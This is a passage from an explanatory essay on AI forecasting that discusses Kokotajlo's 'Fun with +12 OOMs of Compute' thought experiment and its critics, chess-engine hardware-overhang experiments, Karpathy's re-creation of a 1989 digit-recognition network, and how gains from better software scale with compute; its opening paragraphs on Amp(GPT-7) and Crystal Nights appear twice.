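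Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 pieces of text, sound and video. Training takes six operations per parameter for each piece, or 6 × 10^34 FLOP in total. People then write a library of small functions for the model, such as splitting a vague question into concrete ones or checking a claim against search results, and link them into "bureaucracies" that carry out long tasks. An evolutionary search runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copies the best ones with changes, and repeats this 50,000 times. Kokotajlo estimated that the search would take about 10^35 FLOP, but a commenter found two mistakes. Running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, not the six he used, and a function call takes many tokens, not one. If a call takes 1,000 tokens, each generation needs 10^33 FLOP, and training leaves enough compute for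 about 40 generations.

In Crystal Nights, named after a short story, simulated creatures evolve in a planet-sized virtual world until some of them are intelligent. Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, so the builders would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting from large-brained land animals, reducing the food that big brains require, and scattering puzzles that dispense food when solved. He points out that dog breeders got results much faster than natural selection did with wolves.

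## Thought experiments that add hardware and hold methods fixed

To test whether software is holding a capability back, we can imagine that computers suddenly become vastly faster while people know no more than before. In the notation of the first section, A(t) jumps and K(t) stays the same. If builders could then produce the capability, only the cost of computing prevents them from doing so now. Otherwise, they lack some knowledge or need even more hardware.

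A thought experiment that adds hardware is informative only if it specifies a large but finite amount of computing power. With unlimited computing power, builders could run every possible program and keep whichever one passed a test, so almost any capability they could test for would count as achievable.

### A trillion times more computing power

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) imagines that a "Compute Fairy" visits in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster (twelve orders of magnitude, or "OOMs"), with memory and the links between processors improved to match. The deep-learning boom of the next five years still happens. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, and GPT-3 each took about 10^23 FLOP to train. In the story, projects of that kind get 10^35 FLOP, while more ordinary projects in universities and companies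 go from 10^20 to 10^32.

Nobody will have such machines soon. One reader of the post calculated that 10^35 FLOP would take nearly three times the electricity the world generated in 2022, assuming each operation erases a million bits and each erasure uses the minimum energy that physics allows.

Kokotajlo describes five projects that a laboratory might try. One of them, OmegaStar, is AlphaStar made ten million times larger, which gives it about as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. He estimates that a model of that size would need at most 10^30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. Giving it as much practice at each of the 30,000 games in the online store Steam would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which he rounds down to 10^34. The builders could use the remaining compute to train it to predict text, images and video.

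Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model of 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 pieces of text, sound and video. Training takes six operations per parameter for each piece, or 6 × 10^34 FLOP in total. People then write a library of small functions for the model, such as splitting a vague question into concrete ones or checking a claim against search results, and link them into "bureaucracies" that carry out long tasks. An evolutionary search runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 100 million calls each, copies the best ones with changes, and repeats this for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo estimated that the search would take about 10^35 FLOP, but a commenter found two mistakes. Kokotajlo had counted six operations per parameter for each token, when running a model takes two, and one token per function call, when a call can take many. If a call takes 1,000 tokens, each generation takes 10^33 FLOP, and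 the compute left after training is enough for about 40 generations.

In the Crystal Nights thought experiment, named after a short story, simulated creatures evolve in a planet-sized virtual world until some of them are intelligent. Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, so the builders would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting from large-brained land animals, reducing the food that big brains need, and scattering puzzles that dispense food when solved. He points out that dog breeders got results much faster than natural selection did with wolves.

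In Skunkworks, the extra computing power goes to engineering. Each simulation of a rocket engine or other machine gets a million times more computing power, and a program tries 1,000 variations of the design in each of 1,000 generations. As a small precedent, an evolutionary program designed antennas that flew on a NASA spacecraft. A pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a contractor's conventionally designed pair.

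The last project, Neuromorph, begins with a scan of a person's brain. The builders simulate a brain that resembles the scan and fill in what it misses with random but biologically plausible details. With Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, each brain takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, or somewhat less than 10^25 FLOP per simulated year. The budget is enough for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, each simulated for a year, with the builders adjusting the details as they go.

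Kokotajlo then puts the chance of transformative AI appearing in this world by the end of 2020 at 90%. By transformative AI he means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. On his own judgement alone he would say 99%, because he couldn't think of a halfway plausible world in which all five projects fail, but he lowered the figure out of caution and respect for people who disagree.

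Knowledge is not completely fixed in this story. Researchers have five years to learn from their new machines, and Crystal Nights and Neuromorph both use hardware to search for a design that nobody knows. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, commented that searching for better learning algorithms would probably be more productive than simply training bigger networks. Such searches don't invalidate the experiment, because knowing how to search is part of K. Present knowledge could therefore be enough even if nobody can yet describe the finished system.

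### One point on Cotra's curve

Kokotajlo wrote the post after a long study of Cotra's forecast, which starts from a probability distribution over the compute needed to train a transformative model with the knowledge of 2020. The answer to his question about the fairy's world can be read from that distribution as the probability that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough. He measured her chart with a ruler and found its median at roughly 10^35, so her answer is about 50%.

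A higher answer makes the forecast much earlier. If someone accepts the rest of Cotra's model but answers 80%, they have 30 extra points to spread over budgets below 10^35. Spreading them in proportion to her original probabilities multiplies each of those probabilities by 1.6. Her forecast reaches 30% a little after 2040, which becomes 48%, so the median moves from a little after 2050 to a little after 2040. By comparison, when Kokotajlo assumed instead that the price of computing would keep falling at its older, faster rate, the median moved only to about 2045. He had begun several documents about his disagreements with Cotra, but put the others aside to write about the 10^35 question.

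### Would the projects work?

The blogger nostalgebraist, reviewing *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* in its comments, liked the question better than the answers. Forecasters usually imagine an AI and ask how much computing power it would take. This tacitly assumes that building the imagined AI is a sensible use of that much computing power. The same budget may allow an easier way to get the same result, or a better version of it. Such alternatives are much easier to notice if one fixes the budget first and asks what people could build with it.

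The five projects, however, mostly describe their inputs, not how those inputs would produce something transformative. On nostalgebraist's reading, Skunkworks says little more than that a trillion times more computing power would presumably be useful for engineering simulations. Amp(GPT-7) has the same gap. With the budget that trained GPT-3, a laboratory could already have run a smaller version of the search, with about 1,600 bureaucracies over 1,600 generations. Each bureaucracy would have worked for the equivalent of one day, compared with three years in Kokotajlo's version. If that search is too small, the proposal needs to explain what it is too small to achieve and why 50,000 generations would be enough.

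He replied that he had left the arguments out mainly for lack of space, and partly because he didn't like publishing designs for powerful AI. The arguments would have relied on measured trends. Language models had been getting better at predicting text as they grew, and he read the published trend as implying that a model with 10,000 times GPT-3's parameters and training would be close to the best possible. The models had also picked up abilities that nobody had specifically trained them for, and he expected this to continue. He had hoped that critics would take the designs one at a time and explain why each would fail.

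That is a fair request, but the trend he cites measures prediction error. To predict an industrial revolution from it, one also needs to know which jobs a model can do once its error falls to a quarter of GPT-3's, as he expected for GPT-7, and in 2021 nobody could read that off a graph. So nostalgebraist's complaint is right about the post as written, but it isn't evidence that the projects would fail.

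Some critics did examine individual designs. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied Neuromorph to the worm. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms, each with 302 neurons, for a day per worm takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost around $3 at the time. Shah asked why nobody had a working worm if the method had a good chance with a human brain. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate, neuron for neuron. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes can specify each one individually, while human genes can only set general rules for a far larger number of cells. Shah replied that a worm a hundred times harder to simulate would still cost only $300. He expected the main difficulty to be details that the plan leaves open, such as how to connect the neurons to each other and to the senses. Choosing these details arbitrarily would produce gibberish, and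 searching over all of them would soon exhaust the budget. Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the least promising of the five designs, though he still gave it more than an even chance. The slow progress with the worm since then supports Shah's view.

A commenter who works in aerospace raised a similar objection to Skunkworks. A shortage of good experimental data holds up many of this engineer's problems, such as predicting how propellant sloshes in a tank without gravity. A simulation with a million times more computing power would still be wrong wherever its physics was wrong. Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine the project. Engineers already find their simulations useful, and he expected better ones to be more useful, but he didn't know whether the result would be transformative. The fairy brings no data for the language model either. Amp(GPT-7) needs over 300,000 times as many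 training examples as GPT-3 had, and Kokotajlo simply assumes that the world's stock of video, audio and text will provide them.

After talking to people who gave lower answers, he lowered his own from 90% to 80%. Of the 20% chance of failure, he assigned five points to the possibility that the scaling trends flatten, as they arguably had for an earlier kind of language network. He assigned ten to the possibility that an AI can learn long tasks only by practising them, which would make its training require far more computing power. The last five were for obstacles nobody had thought of.

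Kokotajlo's estimates imply about a 5% chance that all five projects fail, which seems low when the trends would have to continue over so many orders of magnitude. If the trends flatten, he expects Amp(GPT-7) to fail and OmegaStar probably with it, but the other three projects don't rely on them. He treated the projects as separate chances, multiplying a 15% chance that OmegaStar and Crystal Nights both fail by a 30% chance that the rest fail as well. But the projects could easily fail together. All except Skunkworks need a score or environment that rewards general ability, so that training or selection can produce it. If nobody knows how to make one, a laboratory could spend 10^35 FLOP on each project and get only systems that are superb at whatever game it had set.

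### From a trillionfold to a millionfold

In a published review of the post, the reviewers argued that even if the projects would work, that wouldn't make an early date more likely, just as a plan for building something with a trillion dollars is no reason to think a million would be enough. The question for the next decade is whether something like a millionfold increase in computing power over 2020 would be enough, and Kokotajlo had designed all five projects for far more than that.

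He answered with an analogy. Suppose you hear that someone is building a bridge, and your guesses about how much steel it needs range from 100 tons to a billion tons. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You can drop the guesses far above that figure and spread their probability over the remaining ones, small as well as large. Similarly, someone who becomes convinced that 10^35 FLOP is enough should think 10^29 more likely than before.

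If you know nothing else, you spread the probability of a ruled-out outcome over the remaining outcomes in proportion. Another reader used two coins to show how this can go wrong. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. Now you learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3. Spreading the lost 25% in proportion gives 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. The right answer is 50% each, because the second coin doesn't affect the first.

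The relevance of five brute-force projects succeeding at 10^35 FLOP depends on why a millionfold increase in compute might be enough. If the main hope of succeeding with less compute is a surprise, such as models suddenly generalising much better than anybody expected, the projects' success is hardly relevant. If the hope is that the same brute force works at a smaller scale, their success is more relevant. The reader with the coins thought the probability of succeeding with less compute should rise, but by less than Kokotajlo's proportional rule implies.

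Kokotajlo's second argument doesn't need the rule. Someone who gives an 80% chance that a trillionfold increase in computing power would be enough, but only a 20% chance that a millionfold increase would, has put 60 percentage points on the six orders of magnitude in between. That is about ten points for each, with only 20 left for everything beyond. So they must think the required increase is much more likely to be eleven orders of magnitude than thirteen, and Kokotajlo didn't see how anybody could know that. One reviewer replied that if even a trillionfold increase failed, there would have to be some fundamental difficulty with the whole approach, and ten times more computing power would then hardly help.

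The reply justifies a steep drop in probability after twelve orders of magnitude, but it gives no reason to concentrate the probability in the few orders just before. A forecaster also doesn't have to accept the 80%. Carlsmith put 65% on a trillionfold increase being enough and 25% on a millionfold increase, which leaves 35% for larger requirements and no steep drop to explain.

### The hypercomputer of 1960

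The outcome of such an experiment also depends on the year it is set in. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky imagines giving a hypercomputer to the researchers of 1960. He suggests they may have known so little about minds that, of the quick ways to reach AGI, the one needing the least computation would have been a vast evolutionary tournament among computer programs. This would have taken about 10^43 operations but required no idea of how to design a mind. By 2021 people also knew gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors, and he estimates that this cut the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude. He also imagines a textbook from the future that would explain how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

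Yudkowsky doesn't trust the biological figures, and offers them only to people who insist on reasoning from biology. They still give an idea of how far R(K) could fall while the capability stays the same. In 1960, a trillionfold speedup from the fairy would not have made the tournament feasible. A computer that normally did a million instructions a second would have done about 3 × 10^25 in a year, and would have needed some 3 × 10^17 years for the tournament. One year of its work would have been enough to train GPT-3 a hundred times, but nobody in 1960 knew how to do that or had 300 billion tokens of machine-readable text.

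Even the tournament requires some knowledge, because somebody has to write the world in which the programs compete and a test that only intelligent programs can pass.

People can also misjudge what a method would do with more hardware. Kokotajlo thought that if he had described Amp(GPT-7) to leading researchers in 2010, they would have doubted that it could produce a grammatical sentence, because nobody had yet measured how language models improve with size. So someone may have low confidence about the fairy's world because they don't know how a method scales, even when the method would work.

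### Methods that cannot use more computing power

In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how its customers would rate films. According to Yudkowsky, the winning entry of 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families, with slightly different settings, to reduce noise. A team today might train a single large model instead, but in his account there was no standard way at the time to turn far more computing power into better results. Widening a neural network helped little, and networks with many layers didn't work, because the signal that corrects the parameters shrank away or grew out of control as it passed back through the layers.

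With a trillion times the hardware, the team could have averaged 107 trillion models. Averaging removes errors that differ from model to model but leaves those that all the models share, so adding more models soon stops helping.

Yudkowsky's other example is the support vector machine, a popular method before deep learning. It separates two classes of examples by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. For a given set of examples and settings, this calculation has one best answer, and more computing cannot improve on it. A bigger computer could handle more examples, which would help up to a point. But Yudkowsky thinks one could have guessed early on that support vector machines would never lead to AGI, because their answers would not keep improving with more computing power. He is writing from memory and with hindsight, and he gives no measurements.

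Chess programs would keep improving with more hardware, but only at chess. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post gave the example of a program that looks 25 moves ahead and considers ten continuations at each move. Each further move multiplies the work by ten, so a trillion times more computing power would let the program look twelve moves further ahead. Another commenter noted that good programs discard most continuations, so the factor is closer to two and the gain would be about 40 moves.

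Extra hardware therefore helps builders with fixed knowledge only if they know a method that keeps getting better at the capability they want with more compute. Let P_m(C) be the performance that method m reaches with compute C, and let p be the performance that counts as having the capability. R(K) is then the smallest C at which some method in K reaches p. If every known method levels off below p, R(K) is infinite, and the fairy's hardware cannot produce the capability until somebody has a new idea.

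In 2021, Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up and trained with the techniques of the day, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance that GPT-style networks would level off within the next six orders of magnitude.

### Three of the twelve orders of magnitude

By 2025, the largest published estimates for a single training run were around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3. That increase covers a little over three of the fairy's twelve orders of magnitude. A run a hundred times larger would still fall almost seven orders of magnitude short.

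Models have improved enormously over those three orders of magnitude, but their developers also changed their methods. They changed the network design, trained models on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, and let them use far more compute on each answer. Some systems now call search tools and hand subtasks to copies of themselves, much as Amp(GPT-7) was supposed to, but they rely on kinds of training that GPT-3 never had. When such a system does something GPT-3 couldn't, the result alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from hardware. Yudkowsky's guess about the exact GPT design also remains untested, although later models went well beyond GPT-4.

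A clean test would be to train a model with unchanged 2020 methods on 10^26 FLOP or more. A laboratory that could afford this has little reason to try, because it would get a much better model by spending the same money on training with newer methods.

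## What better software could have done on old machines

The Compute Fairy improves computers without adding knowledge. We can also ask what people could have done with an old computer if they had known much more. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He was referring to the late 1970s, when he and Moravec had argued about raw power. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook for building AI on a 1995 home computer, which involves a similar claim. He prefers the textbook to the brain as a guide to how far progress could go.

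Both claims are about what is possible in principle, but Yudkowsky's is stronger. McCarthy was addressing whether computers are fast enough to be intelligent, which concerns running a finished program. Yudkowsky's claim also covers building the AI on the home computer, including any learning it has to do. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) treats running an AI separately from training it. Leaving training out, it gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AI at human speed, assuming that somebody already knows how to build the AI and has spent a few years making it more efficient.

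Failed attempts to write a program can't disprove McCarthy's claim, though a working program would prove it. There is also indirect evidence from tasks that computers have since mastered. If an old machine turns out to have been powerful enough for several of them, it is more plausible that it was powerful enough for others. But people may have solved the easier tasks first, so this is weak evidence about general intelligence.

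Neither claim gives a date. McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers thought AI needed fundamentally new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would reach human level. In the transcript *John McCarthy: AI will be simple*, he imagines that AI takes 200 years and that a textbook then explains how to do it. He says the hardest part of the book to write will be explaining why people didn't think of it 200 years earlier. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional logic, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", which Boole invented 150 years later. Both men worked with pen and paper, so better hardware can't explain the delay.

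### Kasparov against a desktop computer

McCarthy also made a testable claim about chess. Once people better understood the thinking behind the game, he wrote, they could build human-level programs that did far less computation than those of his time. The existing programs used large amounts of computation in place of understanding, and he thought that beating a world champion by brute force required examining 200 million positions a second.

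Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips designed for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke asked how much of that hardware better software would have made unnecessary. To imitate slower computers, which examine fewer positions in the same time, he limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading program released in 2016, could examine in a game. He then simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. Finally, he used published benchmarks to match each limit to a processor speed and a year.

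Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a 200-point lead should score about 76% against the weaker player. At full speed under tournament conditions, the chess program Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common desktop processor in 1997, it still rated about 3,000. It dropped to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions a second. The 100 MHz version of Intel's 486 processor, released in 1994, ran about 70 million. By this estimate, a desktop computer with the right program could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM beat him with a supercomputer.

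Hippke nevertheless puts the overhang at roughly ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude. The three-year difference is between a desktop and a supercomputer, so it leaves out most of the gain from software. A fairer comparison uses the date when desktops running the programs of their own time reached Kasparov's level, about 2005 or 2006. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of about 100 in ten years and about 1,000 in fifteen.

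The result also weakens Moravec's use of Deep Blue to support his figure for the brain. Stockfish on the 486 would need about 40,000 times fewer instructions per second than he estimated for matching Deep Blue. If Kasparov did use a thirtieth of his brainpower on chess, the same reasoning now gives about 2 × 10^9 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec based his comparison on the compute that chess required with 1997 software, and better software has since lowered that requirement without changing Kasparov's brain.

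The 1994 date is less certain than the general result. Hippke repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish examines on real processors. He found that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while contemporary desktop programs reached it in about 2006. That is a gap of about nine years, compared with the roughly 15 he estimates for his earlier version. He warns that the years he assigns to processor speeds could be off by a factor of a few for old machines.

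His new figures are also consistent with an earlier date. Interpolation between them gives about 83,000 positions per move for Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 2,850. At 22.5 seconds per move, the average in the rating list he used, that is about 3,700 positions a second. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 a second. A 486 may have been too slow, but a cheap desktop from the second half of the 1990s would probably have been fast enough.

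The chess program Rybka 1.0 also has a rating from a real machine of about the right speed: 2,775 on a 450 MHz AMD processor, according to *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess. That is slightly below Kasparov's level, though the rating comes from a list that rates computers mainly by their games against each other.

The same discussion attributes the savings to examining fewer moves. A program that considers every legal move and reply must examine about 40 continuations at each step. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice, lowers the number to about six. Programs had reduced this to four by the early 1990s, and later to two. If a program looks 20 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player), going from four to two reduces the work by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. At eight half-moves, the factor is only 256.

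This may partly explain why Hippke found a smaller overhang on the slowest machines, where the search is shallow and there is less work to save. But the factor of a million exaggerates the gain in playing strength. Another participant objected that programs that discard more continuations play worse at a given depth.

### An old program on a new computer

Running new software on old hardware is only half of the comparison. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for the other half. He wanted to separate software that is simply better from software that is better only because programmers had adapted it to bigger computers. He proposed two matches. In one, the old program runs at its original speed, and the experimenter measures how little computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the other,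 the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much computing power the old program needs to match it.

The first match measures the compute-equivalent gain from better software at the old program's strength, and the second measures it at the new program's. The two results would be equal only if the gain were the same at every strength.

Hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He ran Rebel 6, from a series of programs that were among the strongest between 1980 and 2005, against a current version of Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. A program that never wins or draws can't get a useful rating, so he turned to two versions of Stockfish that were closer in age.

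Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became only eight times faster in those years. With eight times the computing power, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions in a rating list covering many programs. It is only 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play each other and differences come out too large. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of the progress and software the rest. He tested only games lasting 30 seconds or less.

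Christiano also used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. With the newer software, a team could have won that championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With the old software and newer hardware, it could have spent well over 1,000 times less, so hardware mattered more on this measure. Software mattered far more in reaching the strength of 2015 programs, because in practice nobody could give the old program enough computing power to get there.

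The relevant figure for an overhang on old machines is the gain at the strength those machines could reach, because the gain at modern strength includes improvements that only help fast machines. At the old machines' strength, the gain is 50 for Fritz. Christiano notes that the gain over Deep Blue would be much larger, as one would expect from its special chips and simple search.

The choice of test problems can influence the answer in the same way. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) makes a similar comparison of programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. The experimenters ran programs from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 PC, and programs from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 PC. They wanted problems that were challenging but not entirely out of reach for the old programs or the old computer. Harder problems might have favoured one side, and much easier ones would have hidden the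 difference.

### What a programmer in 1994 would have lacked

Hippke's experiment shows roughly how well the finished program would have played on an old machine, but not whether anyone could have developed it there. Stockfish's developers test each change to the code in thousands of fast games and keep the changes that make the program stronger. A fast desktop processor in 2021 examined about 71 million positions a second, while a 1995 Pentium examined 6,200. Tests that took an hour on the newer machine would have taken about 16 months on the older one.

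Some of the knowledge in a modern chess program therefore comes from more computation than anyone could have bought in 1994. For this reason, Christiano wanted to leave out anything that programmers had made with more computing power than the old program's developers could have bought. Obvious examples, such as the tables that list the best play in every position with up to seven pieces, matter little. These tables take up 140 terabytes but add only about 50 points, and Hippke did without them. The thousands of small decisions that developers made after test games are much harder to separate out. A visitor from 2016 could have given them to a 1994 programmer on a disk, but without the visitor, the programmer would have had to find them with the machines of the time or do without them.

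Hippke's original experiment also gave Stockfish one gigabyte of memory, which he admitted was probably unrealistic for a 486. But he later reported that the amount of memory for storing positions changes its rating by only a few points. Machines of the 486 era could have 128 megabytes, though this was uncommon.

One contributor to *The future of computer chess* (2025) proposes a much stricter test. A real improvement in algorithms should fit into 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory, as programs did on the chess computers of the early 1990s. Otherwise, the contributor argues, the progress may really be in hardware. This test is too strict, since a 486 had far more memory than those devices, and a method that needs a megabyte can still be a new idea. But it is a useful reminder that a program may fail on an old machine for lack of memory, no matter how long it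 is allowed to run.

Programs that rely on neural networks have more trouble with old machines than conventional programs do. Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a trained network, can beat conventional programs on modern hardware. Hippke found that it loses more strength than Stockfish as the computer gets slower, especially without a graphics processor. Leela reaches a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needs about half the computing power to reach the same rating. Some older machines can't run the larger networks.

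In the board game Go, however, better software has greatly reduced the computing power needed to run a strong program, though producing one still took modern hardware. According to a comment on Christiano's post, the program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core, even when it does almost no searching. Older Go programs can't reach that level even on large computing clusters. But the commenter thought it implausible to train such a network on ordinary processors, let alone on those of 20 years earlier.

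### The digit reader of 1989

In one well-documented case, an old machine could probably have produced a better program than it did. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It was one of the first practical networks to learn all its parameters from examples. People had set some parameters of earlier networks by hand, according to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023). LeCun's network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. Training took 23 passes through the images, which lasted three days on a Sun workstation.

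The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy re-created this network in 2022 and trained it on his laptop in about 90 seconds. The original images appear to be lost, so he made similar ones from a larger collection of digits. He then changed the training methods but kept the network the same size, so that reading a digit would take no more computation than before.

| Methods | Training images | Errors on new images |
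|---|---|---|
| 1989, original result | 7,291 | 5.0% |
| 1989, as re-created | 7,291 | 4.1% |
| Modern | 7,291 | 1.6% |
| 1989, as re-created | 50,000 | 2.7% |
| Modern | 50,000 | 1.25% |

With the same amount of data, modern methods removed about 60% of the errors. Karpathy first adopted a standard way of scoring the network's answers, which eliminated its mistakes on the training images but made it slightly worse on new ones. A newer procedure for adjusting the parameters then cut the error rate to 3.6%. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, to give the network more variety, cut it to 2.2%. The last improvement came mainly from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them.

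These methods needed 80 passes through the images instead of 23, which Karpathy estimated would have lengthened training on the Sun from three days to nearly 12. LeCun's group could surely have waited that long. When Karpathy gave the 1989 methods more passes through the same images, the results hardly improved. So the group mainly lacked knowledge, some of which looks very simple now. For example, shifting a picture by one pixel takes no new mathematics, but Karpathy found no mention of it in the 1989 paper.

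The gain looks slightly larger than it was because Karpathy had to guess at parts of the original design, and he judged his changes on the same 2,007 test images he used to report the results. Someone who keeps whatever does best on one test tends to overestimate how well it does elsewhere. This could explain a difference of a few images, but hardly a drop from 82 mistakes to 32.

He also chose from methods that other researchers had already found, often with much larger machines. Each of his trials took minutes but would have taken days on the Sun. Someone in 1989 wouldn't have known which ideas would work and might have spent years on ones that didn't.

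Further improvement required more data or more computing power. Training the 1989 version on 50,000 images for 100 passes lowered its error rate to 2.7%, but somebody would have had to label the extra images. Training would also have taken about three months on the Sun, because it involved showing the network about 30 times as many examples. Karpathy expected that improving on this would take a larger network. Several important inventions since 1989 mainly help networks much bigger than this one, and a tiny version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did worse than LeCun's design. The large vision networks of 2022 did roughly ten million times as many operations per image, so knowing how they worked would have been of little use to somebody with a Sun workstation.

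### How large an overhang can be

Based on his result, Hippke expected that future algorithms would probably use today's hardware more efficiently by a similar factor, two to three orders of magnitude. Chess alone can't support that forecast. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that people study chess because its progress has been unusually long, steady and easy to measure. The commenter wrote that in some other fields a single paper has cut the compute requirement by 20 orders of magnitude, while in others nearly all the progress has come from hardware.

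*“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, a summary of a survey by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, attributes around half of the progress in Go to hardware. It gives a similar share for several physics simulations, though these were chosen because their software was known to have improved. Hardware's contribution to progress in factoring large numbers was unclear. Programmers can easily tell whether a change has helped when a field has a clear score, so chess software may have improved faster than software for a task such as running a company would.

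Two to three orders of magnitude is also far less than McCarthy and Yudkowsky had in mind. If matching the brain takes Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second, a 1995 home computer, at about 10^8, fell short by seven orders of magnitude, and a late-1970s machine, at 10^6, fell short by nine. Better software has produced gains that large for some problems, and the brain may be a poor guide to what a program needs, so their claims could still be true. The chess and handwriting experiments make it more plausible that some old machines had unused potential, but nobody can use them to work out how much potential a machine has for a task that no program can yet do.

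Even for chess, nobody could measure the 1994 overhang until programmers had written Stockfish 8, more than 20 years later, and the resulting figure is only a minimum. By August 2020, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 on modern hardware. Hippke suspected that little of this improvement would carry over to a 486, but if any of it does, a 1994 desktop could have played better chess than his experiment found.

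## Whether older methods would have worked with more computing power

The chess and handwriting experiments gave old machines better methods. Christiano's second chess match did the reverse and gave an old program a better machine. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky applies the same idea to Cotra's forecast. Her model assumed that better methods halve the compute needed for a fixed task every two to three years. If that is right, he writes, it should be possible to:

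- train a language model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with only about twice GPT-2's compute, using a type of network from before the transformer and no other technique invented after 2017;
- play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo, but only the technology of 2006.

The factors of 8 and 16 come from three and four halvings over the roughly nine years before AlphaGo first beat a professional. The same rate gives a factor of about 50 over the 15 years to 2021. On this model, 50 times more compute should have been enough to reproduce any result of 2021 with methods from before deep learning. Yudkowsky clearly believes none of this. He points out that in 2006 researchers had only just found a way to train networks with several layers, and a dozen layers was still too many. But he reports no experiment. He leaves a blank where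 the imaginary researcher in his dialogue should defend the model, and says he can't predict the answer.

Yudkowsky's challenge tests the idea that knowledge multiplies compute, so that one FLOP used with a new method achieves as much as two, or 50, used with an old one. The concept of effective compute also assumes this constant gain. Yudkowsky expects the builders of AGI to find an approach that uses computing power differently, rather than a version of today's approach that needs less of it.

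### A gain that grows with scale

The compute-equivalent gain f(C), where C is the old method's compute, can change with C, so a gain measured at one scale can mislead at another. In an invented example, two methods both have an error rate of 8% when trained with 10^16 FLOP. To halve its error rate, the old method needs 100 times more compute and the new one needs ten times more. The gain is therefore 1 at C = 10^16 FLOP and 10 at C = 10^18 FLOP.

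| Error rate | Old method | New method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10^16 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP | 1 |
| 4% | 10^18 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP | 10 |
| 2% | 10^20 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP | 100 |
| 1% | 10^22 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 1,000 |

A researcher who compares the two methods at a 4% error rate finds that the new one needs a tenth as much computing power as the old one. If they assume the same ratio holds at lower error rates, they will expect the old method to reach a 1% error rate with 10^20 FLOP, when it needs 10^22.

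In general, if the old method's error is proportional to C^(−a) and the new method's to C^(−b), then the gain f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). The gain is constant only if a equals b. In the example, a is half of b, so the gain grows with the square root of C. If the old method's error levelled off at 3%, no amount of compute would get it to 2%, and the gain at 2% error would be infinite.

### Old results with less compute

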